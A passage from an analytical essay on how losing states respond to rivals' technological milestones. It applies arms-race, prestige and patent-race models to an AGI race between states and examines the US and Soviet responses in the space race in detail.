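Suppose that none of this helps the trailing state much, and the leader has a year in which nobody else has AGI. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern mostly challenges people who favour racing to say what happens next. The leader could, for example, hack its rivals' AI programmes on a massive scale, seek international approval for air strikes, share the technology to buy its rivals off, or do nothing and enjoy rapid economic growth until they catch up. He suspects that most people who favour racing have not chosen among these options, and he asks why they are sure that the government of the day would carry out their plan rather than an easier stopgap.

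Gwern says that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious rival projects. He mentions the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to attack Moscow at once, which could in theory have preserved the American monopoly but was never going to happen. He rejects the answer that the leader could ask its AI for a plan, because the AI might only propose an option the leader had already refused. This assumes that people can already think of all the options, which may be untrue if the AI is far more intelligent than they are, but a government could hardly rely on the AI to find a better one.

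Arbel and Tokson think that a leader could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Destroying that ability would mean monitoring the rival indefinitely to make sure it didn't resume the research. They say that politicians who mean this by winning should say so openly.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, found that most advocates of racing do not say what happens after America gets ahead. The main exception was Amodei, who has proposed that a group of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, limit their adversaries' access to chips, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support them. He hopes that even their worst adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. This plan does not require a war, but the chip restrictions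 would have to work for long enough. Mateusz doubts that they would, because China is not far behind and could probably learn to make what it now has to import.

Mateusz also doubts that America would attack. It did not bomb Moscow in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s. Cyber sabotage might be more acceptable, but Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, took years to prepare, and China would be much harder to penetrate. States have sometimes bombed a weaker country's nuclear facilities, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and the United States did in Iran in 2025, but those countries had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China has hundreds.

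So the argument is strong as long as the trailing state can retaliate. It is much weaker if AI could remove that ability, as Aschenbrenner expects, or allow the bloodless first strike that Bostrom describes.

### Adoption and invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a different reason why the first country to reach a milestone may not benefit most. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and combine well with other inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Ding argues that such technologies shift economic power towards the country that adopts them most widely, whoever invented them.

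*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses Ding's cases. Germany made the celebrated breakthroughs in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because machine tools spread through its factories. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding attributes the difference largely to education and training. Countries do well when they produce many ordinary engineers who can put a technology to use, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

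This suggests that a trailing state could lose the race to build the best AI and still gain more from AI than the winner. It might do better by redirecting money towards adoption than by speeding up its research. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, thinks China is doing something like this, still investing in research but favouring cheap models that people in other countries can download and run themselves. Ding thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI through its economy, while ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes China as apparently ahead in adoption.

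In the same discussion of Ding's book, David Kang argues that Japan never had the population to overtake America, however widely it used computers. Ding replies that Japan's GDP reached about 71% of America's in the early 1990s, and that China's is only around 65% today. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory explains the past but is hard to use in advance, because nobody knows for certain which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can make a reasonable guess from patents, by counting how many fields mention a technology.

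Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the most important objection for AI. They ask whether it might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. In Ding's cases, adoption was slow because people had to learn new skills and reorganize their work. An AI that could do the engineers' jobs might do much of this itself, and the country with the best AI would then also adopt it fastest. Sytsma's model represents this effect as ρ. ChinaTalk similarly reports the expectation that self-improving AI would soon widen the American lead despite China's strength in adoption. Ding's argument is therefore most convincing for AI that still needs many skilled people to be useful.

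### What evidence would weaken the view

If this view is right about how quickly knowledge leaks, followers should match each new kind of AI soon after they learn that it exists. Longer delays each time would count against the view. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the delays were getting shorter. But so far followers have mostly been chasing publicly available models, which they can study and copy. A better test would be how long they take to match a system that its developer keeps for its own research.

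If followers had the leader's methods, or even its models, but stayed behind for years because they couldn't get enough chips, AI would look more like lithography and stealth aircraft than Arbel and Tokson expect. Ding's part of the argument would be weaker if the country with the strongest AI also saw its productivity rise first, without having trained more people to use it.

Evidence about what governments are willing to do would bear on Gwern's question. A leading state might show that it could stop a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme without starting a war, or a rival might accept an offer like Amodei's because it saw no hope of catching up. The view would be seriously weakened if a trailing state badly wanted to continue but couldn't, though not if it stopped because it no longer thought the goal was worth the money.

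## The view that it depends on what the loser stands to lose

Whether a goal is worth the money depends partly on what happens to a state that goes without it. A state whose rival has a powerful new weapon may be in danger until it has one too. If the rival has landed on the Moon, the state has lost some admiration, and if the rival has a faster airliner, it may have lost only some sales. Some researchers think these differences explain why some losers carry on and others stop. If so, no single rule about milestones will fit every case. The political scientist Vally Koubi developed the idea for weapons, and Joslyn Barnhart did so for national prestige. Economists have a much larger literature on companies that race for patents.

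### Koubi's model of a weapons race

Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) starts from the observation that a breakthrough in weapons can quickly change how much power each state has. Her example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American programme to shoot down nuclear missiles, which might have greatly reduced the value of the Soviet nuclear arsenal if it had worked. Her model adapts economists' models of patent races to two states trying to build the same weapon.

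Each state has to complete three stages of development, one after another. In every period it chooses *p*, the probability that it will complete its current stage in that period, and pays a cost of

c(*p*) = 4*p*³

An even chance of success costs 0.5 and certainty costs 4, so hurrying is expensive.

Once one state has the weapon, two quantities determine what the other does. R₂ is the loss a state suffers in each period when its rival has the weapon and it does not. W is the benefit of having the weapon even when the rival has it too. If the weapon's only use is to deter a rival that has it, R₂ is large and W is zero. If it also impresses neighbouring states, W is positive.

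Consider a loser with one stage left. If it chooses the same *p* in every period, it will need 1/*p* periods on average, so the whole business will cost it

R₂/*p* + 4*p*²

The first term is the harm the loser suffers while it waits, and the second is the cost of the programme. A higher *p* reduces the first and increases the second. The total is lowest when *p*³ = R₂/8. Spending in each period, 4*p*³, is then R₂/2, so the loser spends half as much on catching up as it loses by being behind. The same *p* is best at every stage, so it is easy to work out how long a state that starts from nothing would take to complete all three.

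| Loss per period (R₂) | Best *p* | Spending per period | Average time for three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 12.9 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 7.6 periods |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 5.2 periods |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 4.4 periods |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 periods |

If R₂ rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the loser's *p* rises from 0.57 to 0.68 and its spending rises by two-thirds, but the time it needs to catch up falls by only about a sixth. Two states could therefore fear a rival's weapon to very different degrees and still have similar catch-up lags, so spending is a much better sign of that fear than the lag is.

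Under the formula, the loser never concedes if R₂ is above zero, because conceding would mean losing R₂ for ever, and that loss would eventually exceed the cost of any programme. The loser also tries equally hard however far behind it is, whether it has one stage left or three.

If R₂ is zero and W is positive, the loser still wants the weapon, but nothing gets worse while it waits. The expected cost of a stage is then only 4*p*², which falls as the loser works more slowly, so it continues without urgency. If R₂ and W are both zero, the loser has nothing left to gain, and the race ends with the first success.

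If the winner is certain to preempt by destroying the loser's programme before it finishes, spending on the programme achieves nothing, and the loser's best *p* is zero even though it goes on suffering R₂. A less certain threat also discourages a state that cares more about the present than the future. In an invented example, such a state gives each period 10% less weight than the one before, R₂ is 1.5, and one stage remains. With no threat, it would choose a *p* of 0.52. With a 90% chance that the leader would wreck the finished weapon and force it to repeat the stage, it would choose 0.31 and spend about 80% less. Before anyone has the weapon, though, the prospect of preemption should make both sides hurry, because losing would be harder to reverse.

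Koubi also considers espionage, which lets the state that is behind learn from the state that is ahead. Suppose spies give the loser an extra 0.2 chance of completing its stage in each period, on top of *p*. If R₂ is 1.5 and the state again weighs all periods equally, the best *p* falls from 0.57 to 0.49 and spending falls by nearly 40%. But the total chance of success rises to 0.69, so the loser catches up sooner while spending less. Someone looking only at its budget might think it had begun to give up.

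The claim that the loser never concedes holds only if the state cares about the distant future as much as the present, or if a very small programme costs almost nothing. In practice, a government will probably give more weight to the near future, and it has to pay for a laboratory and its staff however slowly they work. Suppose a state again gives each period 10% less weight than the one before and has one stage left. If it was losing 1.5 per period, it would concede only if the fixed cost exceeded 9.5 per period, but if it was losing 0.1, it would concede once the fixed cost exceeded about 0.16. So the loser concedes when R₂ is small compared with the cost of keeping a programme open, even if R₂ is not zero.

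### How well the model fits the evidence

Koubi compared the model with American spending on missiles and antimissile systems, and with the rivalry between India and Pakistan. The American government behaved as though military technology mattered a great deal. From 1981 to 1987 it increased its defence budget by 38% in real terms and doubled its spending on military research and development, from about $21 billion to $42 billion. In the early 1980s the two superpowers accounted for about half of the world's military spending but 80% of its spending on military research.

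These figures are hard to interpret as evidence about losers. A state that is behind in missiles spends more on missile research, but so does a state that is ahead and wants to stay there, or one that hopes to make its rival's missiles useless, as the United States did with the Strategic Defense Initiative. Officials' beliefs about their position also matter, and during the missile gap of the late 1950s those beliefs were badly wrong.

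There is also some doubt about how closely the superpowers watched each other. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, dispute the idea that American programmes drove Soviet ones. They quote Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". They also cite a 1981 Pentagon history that found complex patterns of mutual influence and warned against sweeping generalisations about cycles of action and reaction. They wanted to defend American nuclear modernisation against critics who said it would start an arms race, so they had a reason to play down Soviet reactions. But they do not deny that the two countries influenced each other.

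Brown's remark is weaker evidence against Koubi's model than against a simple tit-for-tat account. In her model, a state that has lost the race responds to the harm it is suffering, regardless of what its rival spends that year. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues also cite, found that the Soviet Union did respond to qualitative American advances in technology, while the number of weapons it built depended mostly on the needs of its own arms industry. A milestone is a qualitative advance, so this is roughly what Koubi would expect. Total spending is therefore a poor test of her model, because it mixes research with production.

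Pakistan looks like a state that would not concede. It decided to seek a bomb in early 1972, and it kept working for decades after India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, although Pakistan was much smaller and poorer than India. When India tested again in May 1998, Pakistan carried out its own tests 17 days later.

The case fits the model, but Pakistan's decision came two years before India's first explosion and just after India had defeated it in a conventional war. Its leaders may have wanted a bomb because of India's army as much as India's bomb, in which case R₂ would have been positive even if India had never tested a bomb. Both of Koubi's cases are also famous rivalries, so they are unlikely to include a state that quietly gave up.

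### Barnhart's theory of prestige races

A state can also respond to a rival's success when that success does not threaten it. Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, calls the resulting competition a prestige race. A state has prestige when everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admirable quality, so a state can have prestige without having the quality. Prestige is also zero-sum, because an achievement that many states share impresses nobody.

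Barnhart thinks a security race can start between any two enemies, however unequal, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and Iran. A prestige race needs competitors of nearly equal rank. It starts when a slightly lower-ranked state does something impressive in a field on which the top state's reputation rests. If a very poor country launched the first satellite, people would be surprised but would not start to see it as the world's leading power. The risk of a prestige race is greatest when two states already look so similar that people are unsure which is ahead.

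In a prestige race, the higher-ranked state usually loses the milestone. Barnhart expects it to react late, because it is content with the status quo and prestige projects are expensive. By the time it decides to compete, the threat to its position seems severe, so it spends too much. A security race should go differently, since a threatened state has strong reason to respond at once.

The response has to be visible because its purpose is to change what people believe about each other's beliefs. A secret achievement brings no prestige, although a secret weapon can still protect a country. Ordinary people must also be able to see what the achievement means without an expert's help, so a dramatic feat works better than a technical advance, even if the advance is more useful.

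Barnhart notes that a high-ranking state that merely repeats a lower-ranking state's achievement may look as if it can only follow. The first achievement usually settles the field in which the two states will compete, but the loser can choose which feat to attempt within it. So concern for prestige should often lead the loser to redirect its efforts towards a goal that the rival has not yet reached and that the public will find more impressive.

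Domestic politics can make all this more likely, because in a democracy an opposition party can accuse the government of letting the country fall behind. Some leaders also care more about rank than others. Barnhart contrasts Kaiser Wilhelm II and John F. Kennedy, who cared a great deal, with Otto von Bismarck and Dwight Eisenhower, who arguably cared less.

Barnhart's main evidence is the American response to Sputnik, but she finds the same pattern in the competition for African colonies. Britain already had the largest empire, and its governments were reluctant to add to it through the 1870s and 1880s. Between 1890 and 1894 France nearly doubled its African territory. The French gains posed little threat to Britain's safety or trade, yet by 1895 both main British parties supported expansion. An example from the nuclear arms race is harder to classify. As the Soviet arsenal grew, American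 officials designed U.S. forces so that nobody would see the Soviets as superior, "even if the perception is not technically justified", as Harold Brown put it.

The nuclear example shows how hard it is to separate the motives. Brown could have replied that perceptions were themselves a security matter, because America would be in more danger if other countries, or the Soviet leaders, thought it was weaker. Barnhart accepts that the two motives often occur together, but suggests looking at what the state buys, since prestige matters more when a state spends heavily on showy things with little military use. One of her examples is a fifteenth-century contest to build the most powerful cannon, which produced guns too big to move with an army.

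In terms of Koubi's model, prestige gives the loser an R₂, because the loser suffers for as long as people rank it lower. But it could end that loss by doing something else that impressed people more, and there is hardly any W for coming second. If the original leader then outdid the newcomer, the newcomer would have little reason to finish an identical project. It could concede safely if it could bear the embarrassment.

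### Why companies give up and some states don't

In economists' standard model of races between companies, firms compete to make a discovery, and the first to succeed gets a patent that keeps the others out. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a tiny head start can end such a race immediately. Suppose a discovery is profitable for one firm working alone, but two firms would both expect to lose money if they kept going until one of them succeeded. A firm's chance of success improves with experience, and at some point it can expect a profit even with a competitor. The firm with the head start reaches that point first and then has no reason to leave, so the other firm would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at once to save its money.

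This changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. It might get lucky with an early breakthrough, or it might make progress that the leader doesn't notice in time to respond. In such races, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and the others drop out once one firm gets far enough ahead. Secrecy can therefore keep a follower in the race by giving it a chance to surprise the leader.

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) presents the model that Koubi later adapted. Two firms race to complete two stages, and each pays a fixed cost as well as the cost of its research for as long as it stays in the race. Suppose there is no discounting, the fixed cost is 10, the research cost is the square of the firm's speed, and the winner's prize is 20. A follower that draws level can expect a net gain of only about 5.7 from the rest of the race, because it still has to compete for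 the prize. Drawing level would cost it at least 6.3, so it drops out. With a prize of 30, drawing level would be worth 9.4, and it would stay.

Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower catches up. In their simulations, which covered a wide range of prizes and costs, the firm that fell behind never increased its effort, although the mathematics does not rule out an increase. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader also tries harder than the follower, and effort grows as the gap narrows.

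In some later models, a firm that falls behind can have reason to keep competing. In many older models, including Grossman and Shapiro's, the work a firm had already put into a stage did not improve its chance of finishing it. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, let firms build up knowledge and found that, under some conditions, the firm behind works to catch up. In *Two Ways to the Top*, a follower can choose between an ordinary method, which gets more expensive the further behind it is, and a "crazy" one, which is less likely to work but costs the same at any distance. It chooses the crazy method when it is far enough behind. This resembles redirecting, although the firm is still trying to take the lead in the same market.

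The best-known evidence comes from disk drives, where engineers can measure progress by how much data fits on a disk. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did. One explanation is that a leader's new drive mostly replaces its own sales, while a trailing firm can take sales from its rivals. The effect was smaller where firms made drives for their own use or where many new firms were entering. Franco and Filson (2000), in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, cite a more relevant finding from Lerner's work, that firms close behind the leader tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry.

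Commercial followers often give up when they are far behind, but often try harder when they are close. Experiments in which people play the part of firms are less clear about how wide the gap must be before followers give up. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired up players who chose in each round whether to invest nothing, a little or a lot. Players who were level invested the most, and followers invested less than leaders. In an earlier experiment by Zizzo, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and followers kept competing even when the gap was wide. People may persist longer than a profit-maximising firm should, which is relevant when the competitor is a government.

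Patent records give a much broader sample. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) looked for pairs of applications that claimed the same invention at nearly the same time, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did with the telephone in 1876. They found that 10–11% of patents had been in such a race. Winners were 11% more likely than losers to do further work on the invention, but many losers carried on by inventing around the patent. The method misses firms that dropped out before applying, so it probably makes losers look more persistent than they are.

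A firm that is far behind in a patent race can leave the industry, which stops its losses and lets its shareholders invest elsewhere. A state cannot leave a rivalry in the same way, because the rival's weapon still threatens it after it closes its own programme. This is the main difference between a patent race and Koubi's model, and it explains why the distance between competitors matters so much more in a patent race.

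It also means that the technology alone doesn't determine what kind of race is under way. A chip company that is ten years behind should probably close its factory, but its government may cover its losses to keep the factory open if it thinks the country's army depends on those chips.

### What a trailing state would lose to a rival's transformative AI

In terms of Koubi's model, the two views described earlier differ largely over preemption. If the leader could wreck the loser's programme, the loser would have to accept even an enormous R₂. If the leader couldn't or wouldn't, a high R₂ would be a reason for the loser to try harder.

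A secure nuclear force would protect a trailing state's programme from preemption, but it would also make the state safer while it was behind, which would lower R₂ and the urgency of catching up. If better AI threatened to make those weapons useless, R₂ would rise sharply, and the state should accelerate.

The economic loss could be quite different. If a trailing state could soon buy or copy the leader's AI, it would lose little by waiting, and W would be high because AI is useful whether or not a rival has it. The model would then predict steady work without much urgency, and copying by distillation or theft would further reduce the loss from waiting. If the lead widened by itself, as in RAND's model, the trailing state would lose much more by waiting.

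The prestige explanation is harder to apply to AI. Barnhart wrote in 2022 that advances in AI were often hard for ordinary people to see or understand, which made them poor symbols of national leadership. She thought this might partly explain why the United States had not yet started a state-led race, although China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The announcement made little sense if China wanted only a military advantage, because it invited the United States to spend more. It made more sense as a way to present China as a confident challenger. Barnhart expected that if the countries began competing for prestige, politicians would press scientists for spectacular uses of AI, which could be benign, such as solving a social problem that had seemed hopeless.

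### What the historical cases should show

If the stakes decide how losers behave, the cases should sort themselves by what the trailing state was afraid of losing.

| What the loser loses | When it should carry on | What it should do | When it should concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Even from far behind | Match the rival quickly, in secret if need be | If the rival can preempt, or the threat is small |
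| Prestige | If it is close to the rival in rank | Attempt a more impressive feat in public | If the rival has already outdone it |
| Sales | If it is close behind or can leapfrog | Catch up, or invent around the leader's product | If it is far behind |

If this view is right, the losers of the races to the atomic and hydrogen bombs should have sped up their own programmes, whatever the cost and however far behind they started. Their spending should be a better measure of their fear than the time they took to catch up, and help from spies should have shortened that time without necessarily raising the budget. A loser should have been discouraged only if it believed the leader would attack its programme.

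If Barnhart's theory is right, the country that lost the first milestone in the space race should have looked for a bigger and more visible one, and the country that lost the last great milestone should have been free to stop or change its goal. It would count against the theory if either country had spent heavily to repeat the other's feat exactly, or had hidden its best results for no military reason.

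The supersonic airliner is the best opportunity to see R₂ near zero. A country without one was in no military danger, so it should have been able to concede with little loss unless its leaders thought their prestige was at stake. In semiconductors, companies far behind should mostly have given up, and the exceptions should be companies whose governments saw chips as a security matter.

This argument easily becomes circular, because nobody can observe R₂ directly and we may assume that a state which carried on must have had a lot to lose. To test the view, we need evidence about the stakes that is independent of the response, such as what officials wrote about the danger before they chose, or whether the defence ministry provided the money. Secrecy is also useful evidence, since a government that hides its programme cannot be pursuing it for prestige, at least until it is ready to reveal the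 result.

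## How did the losers in the space race respond?

The Soviet Union beat the United States to the first satellite in October 1957 and the first human spaceflight in April 1961, but the United States made the first crewed flight to the Moon in December 1968 and the first crewed landing in July 1969. After its defeats, the United States spent more than ever on space, while the Soviet Union eventually gave up on the Moon, so people can cite the space race as evidence that losers try harder or that they quit. Minutes, diaries and decrees from both governments, many of them secret at the time, help show what officials thought they stood to lose and whether either country stopped because its rival had beaten it.

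### Eisenhower's reluctant response to Sputnik

Eisenhower had good reasons to do very little about Sputnik. The satellite carried a radio transmitter and a battery that lasted three weeks, but no scientific instruments. Barnhart recounts that Soviet engineers had planned a more sophisticated satellite, but built this simple one in a month to launch before the Americans. Thirty-eight days before the launch, the Soviet Union had announced that it had a missile able to reach any part of the world, so American officials learned almost nothing new about its weapons from Sputnik. The launch also set a precedent for flying over other countries in space, which the administration wanted because the CIA was secretly developing reconnaissance satellites.

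After the Soviets launched Sputnik, Eisenhower told reporters that his apprehensions had risen "not one iota". His critics disagreed, partly out of self-interest. Lyndon Johnson, a Democratic senator who hoped to become president, held public hearings on the country's preparedness, and one of his aides thought the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water". Ordinary Americans seem to have been calmer. In a Gallup poll the week after the launch, only half said they were surprised that the Soviets had been first, and 61% thought satellites would probably serve good purposes.

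Officials had more reason to worry about opinion abroad. In a survey of French people, 59% expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, and 18% expected the United States to. French support for neutrality in the Cold War rose from 39% to 57% in the year to October 1958, though other events in France that year, including the fall of the Fourth Republic and Charles de Gaulle's return to power, may have contributed.

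Eisenhower gave in to pressure in stages. He insisted that the first American satellite launch go ahead on time in December 1957, despite scientists' warnings of technical problems, and the rocket exploded two seconds after lift-off. He also asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion to speed up existing missile programmes, but admitted that two-thirds of it was "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need for acceleration". By that account, only about $430 million was for military needs, although spending more on missiles after losing a milestone in rocketry made the response look like a security race from the outside.

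In 1958 Eisenhower wanted to leave space to the Defense Department, which he expected to avoid expensive stunts. He accepted a separate civilian agency, NASA, even though it meant paying for two space programmes, and later conceded that its basis was psychological. The same year his administration authorised the Saturn rocket, which would lift 20 tons into space. Saturn had no use as a missile and would cost at least half a billion dollars, but Eisenhower thought it was the one project that would have a major psychological effect. He refused to send people to the Moon, saying he would not "hock his jewels" to do it.

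### Kennedy's new finish line

By 1960 the United States had launched more satellites than the Soviet Union, and more sophisticated ones, and the *New York Times* judged that it was clearly ahead in the science. By Bostrom's counts, given earlier, it took four months to match the first Soviet satellite and one month to match the first Soviet human spaceflight. The second figure understates the lag, because it compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth with Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute suborbital flight in May 1961. John Glenn did not orbit until February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. Even so, the United States could have relaxed at about this point if it had only wanted to close a technical gap, but its largest spending on space was still to come.

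Few people noticed the American achievements. The *New York Post* asked whether extra gadgets made up for being six months late. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the country was losing prestige. Within three months of his taking office, Gagarin had flown in space and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a "space program which promises dramatic results in which we could win". Johnson suggested landing people on the Moon, and Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May 1961.

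Choosing a distant goal helped the United States. The Soviet lead came from a large rocket that already existed, but neither country had one that could take people to the Moon's surface and back, so both would have to build something new. A competitor that is a year behind has to work twice as fast to draw level on a two-year project, but only about 14% faster on an eight-year one.

Kennedy's decision to aim for the Moon was a case of both redirecting and accelerating. He stopped competing for milestones the Soviet Union had already reached and moved money to a feat that would outshine them. But the new goal was in the same field, needed more powerful versions of the same machines, and cost far more than Eisenhower had been willing to spend. The Apollo programme took over 4% of the federal budget at its height. Whether a loser has changed races therefore depends on how broadly one defines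 the race. The United States lost the race to put a person in orbit and moved on, but in the broader race to lead in space it was behind and sped up.

Before choosing the Moon, Kennedy looked for a more useful project. He said he would have chosen an achievement on Earth, such as desalinating seawater, if it had been as dramatic and convincing, and he would have traded space for medical programmes or foreign aid if Congress had been willing to pay for them. In a private meeting in 1962, NASA's leaders asked him to balance the Moon landing against other research. He told them that everything should be tied to reaching the Moon before the Russians, and that otherwise the spending made no sense, because "I am not that interested in space". In September 1963 he proposed to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. This offer suggests he did not think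 Soviet astronauts on the Moon would endanger the United States.

The American response to Sputnik fits Barnhart's theory of prestige races closely, but it is also the theory's main example, so it doesn't test the theory well. The Soviet response is a better test because Barnhart left it out of the analysis.

### The Soviet Union's late start

Soviet leaders saw no need to answer Kennedy's speech, because they were ahead and few of them thought the Americans were serious. Until 1988, Soviet censors prevented historians from writing honestly about what happened next. Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), published by NASA, reconstructs the programme from memoirs and documents that came out afterwards.

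On 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy had committed the United States to a Moon landing, the Soviet Union committed itself to one by decree. Siddiqi found an original draft of the decree in a Moscow archive and described the decree in *A secret uncovered* (2004). The government set a target of 1967–68, which left three or four years for work the Americans had given themselves more than eight years to do. It budgeted 700 million roubles for the landing between 1965 and 1970, but by January 1973 the programme had cost 3.6 billion. The seven officials, scientists and designers who proposed the plan told the Communist Party's leaders that it should strengthen the country's "priority" in space. They therefore wanted both prestige and to be first, but the late start made being first unlikely.

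The decree also divided the work between two rival designers. Sergei Korolev, the designer behind Sputnik and Gagarin's flight, got the landing and a giant new rocket called the N1. Vladimir Chelomey got a separate project to fly cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. When Chelomey fell behind in 1965, Korolev asked the government to stop work on his rival's rocket and combine both projects around the N1. Officials gave Korolev the flyby spacecraft but kept Chelomey's rocket, later known as Proton, to launch it. They wanted a triumph in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution in November 1967, and a flyby seemed possible by then. Siddiqi compares the arrangement to NASA running two lunar projects at once, with different rockets and spacecraft.

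Personal loyalties and feuds made things worse. Korolev chose a heavy guidance system for the flyby craft because an old friend's institute had designed it, although his own engineers warned that it could delay the project by two or three years. He had also fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, who refused to build N1 engines that used the propellants Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to a designer of aircraft engines, and the N1's first stage ended up with thirty fairly small engines. Siddiqi (2014) noted in *Fighting Each Other* that people looking back on the N1's failure repeatedly brought up this quarrel, though poor management, technical limits and shortages had also troubled the project from the beginning.

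Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy, Vasily Mishin, took over. The armed forces controlled much of the money and preferred to spend it on missiles rather than the Moon program. To save money and time, Mishin's bureau never fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground, so all the engines ran together for the first time at the first launch.

### What changed after Apollo 8 and Apollo 11

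The table sets the main American and Soviet events side by side.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| December 1968 | Apollo 8 takes a crew into lunar orbit | Crewed flyby does not go ahead |
| February–March 1969 | Apollo 9 tests the lander in Earth orbit | First N1 fails; leaders postpone crewed flybys indefinitely |
| July 1969 | Apollo 11 lands | Second N1 fails and wrecks the launch complex |
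| 1970 | NASA cancels three later landings | Flyby programme ends; government approves space stations |
| June 1971 | Apollo landings continue | Third N1 fails |
| November–December 1972 | Apollo 17 makes the last landing | Fourth N1 fails |
| May–June 1974 | No Moon programme | Government suspends the N1 |
| February 1976 | Space Shuttle in development | Government formally ends the N1 and approves its own shuttle |

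One of the two Soviet lunar projects, a crewed flyby, was nearly ready when the Americans overtook it. An uncrewed Soviet craft had carried two tortoises around the Moon and back in September 1968, and planners hoped to send a crew that December. But the next capsule crashed on its return and the Proton rocket was unreliable, so no crew flew. Apollo 8 then achieved more than a flyby by orbiting the Moon. Within three months Soviet leaders had indefinitely postponed any crewed flight, and the remaining craft flew without crews until the programme ended in 1970.

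In this case, the rival's success does seem to have ended the crewed project, because the Soviet Union could no longer be first. Technical failures explain why the Soviet Union was late, but engineers could probably have fixed them, and they kept flying the same craft without people.

Soon after Apollo 8, Boris Chertok, one of Mishin's senior designers, openly admitted that the Soviet Union could not beat the Americans to the Moon's surface, which insiders had privately accepted for over a year. He added that the Soviet space programme had less money than the American one and spent it less rationally. At meetings in January 1969, the designers looked for a goal that would eclipse Apollo. Mishin and a colleague discussed neutralising the American success with missions to Mars, in which a robot would bring back soil in 1973, a crew would orbit the planet in 1975 and a landing would follow in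 1977. An officer from the missile forces suggested that space stations would soften the effect of the American achievements. Most of those present wanted to keep working on the Moon landing, now with two rockets for each mission, while preparing to go to Mars.

Like Kennedy in 1961, the Soviet designers chose a feat their rival had not yet attempted, in their case reaching Mars. But Kennedy had chosen a single goal and persuaded Congress to pay for it, whereas the Soviet designers added Mars to a Moon programme that was already short of money and whose rocket had never flown. In January 1969, Soviet leaders also ordered faster work on robotic probes, hoping to bring back lunar soil before the Americans did. The probe they sent in July crashed into the Moon while Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were still on it.

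The N1 first flew on 21 February 1969. Its control system was supposed to shut down any failed engine and the one opposite it, to keep the rocket balanced, but it wrongly shut down two healthy engines at the start. Vibration then broke a small pipe, and the leak caught fire. The fire burned through the control system's cables, causing it to shut down the other twenty-eight engines after 69 seconds. The second N1, launched on 3 July, fell back and destroyed its launch complex, which delayed the programme by two years.

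Soviet engineers kept working on a Moon landing. They tested the lunar lander in Earth orbit, without a crew, three times in 1970 and 1971, and launched two more N1 rockets, which also failed. They also planned longer stays on the Moon than those of the Apollo astronauts, and a station about 100 metres long in Earth orbit.

For about twenty years, Soviet officials publicly denied that there had been a race and said their country preferred robots and space stations. Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general who managed the cosmonauts, complained in his diary of "unrestrained lying". In June 1969 the CIA thought a Soviet landing unlikely before 1972, which implies that it believed the programme was real. But anyone who relied on Soviet statements would have concluded that the Soviet Union had never competed, when it was still secretly spending billions of roubles to catch up.

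The Soviet shift to space stations was also real. The government approved a small station in February 1970 and launched it, as Salyut, the following year. At first its planners still timed their work around the Americans. They wanted to launch a second station before NASA's much larger Skylab, and early enough to take some of the publicity from the Apollo 16 landing in April 1972. The launch slipped to July, and a rocket failure destroyed the station. Salyut 6, launched in 1977, was far more successful. It received sixteen crews in four years, four of which set endurance records, while the United States made only one crewed flight. Many Western observers concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead in space. The change of direction had worked, but only after nearly ten years, and partly because the Americans had almost stopped flying crews.

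### Why the Moon landing programme ended

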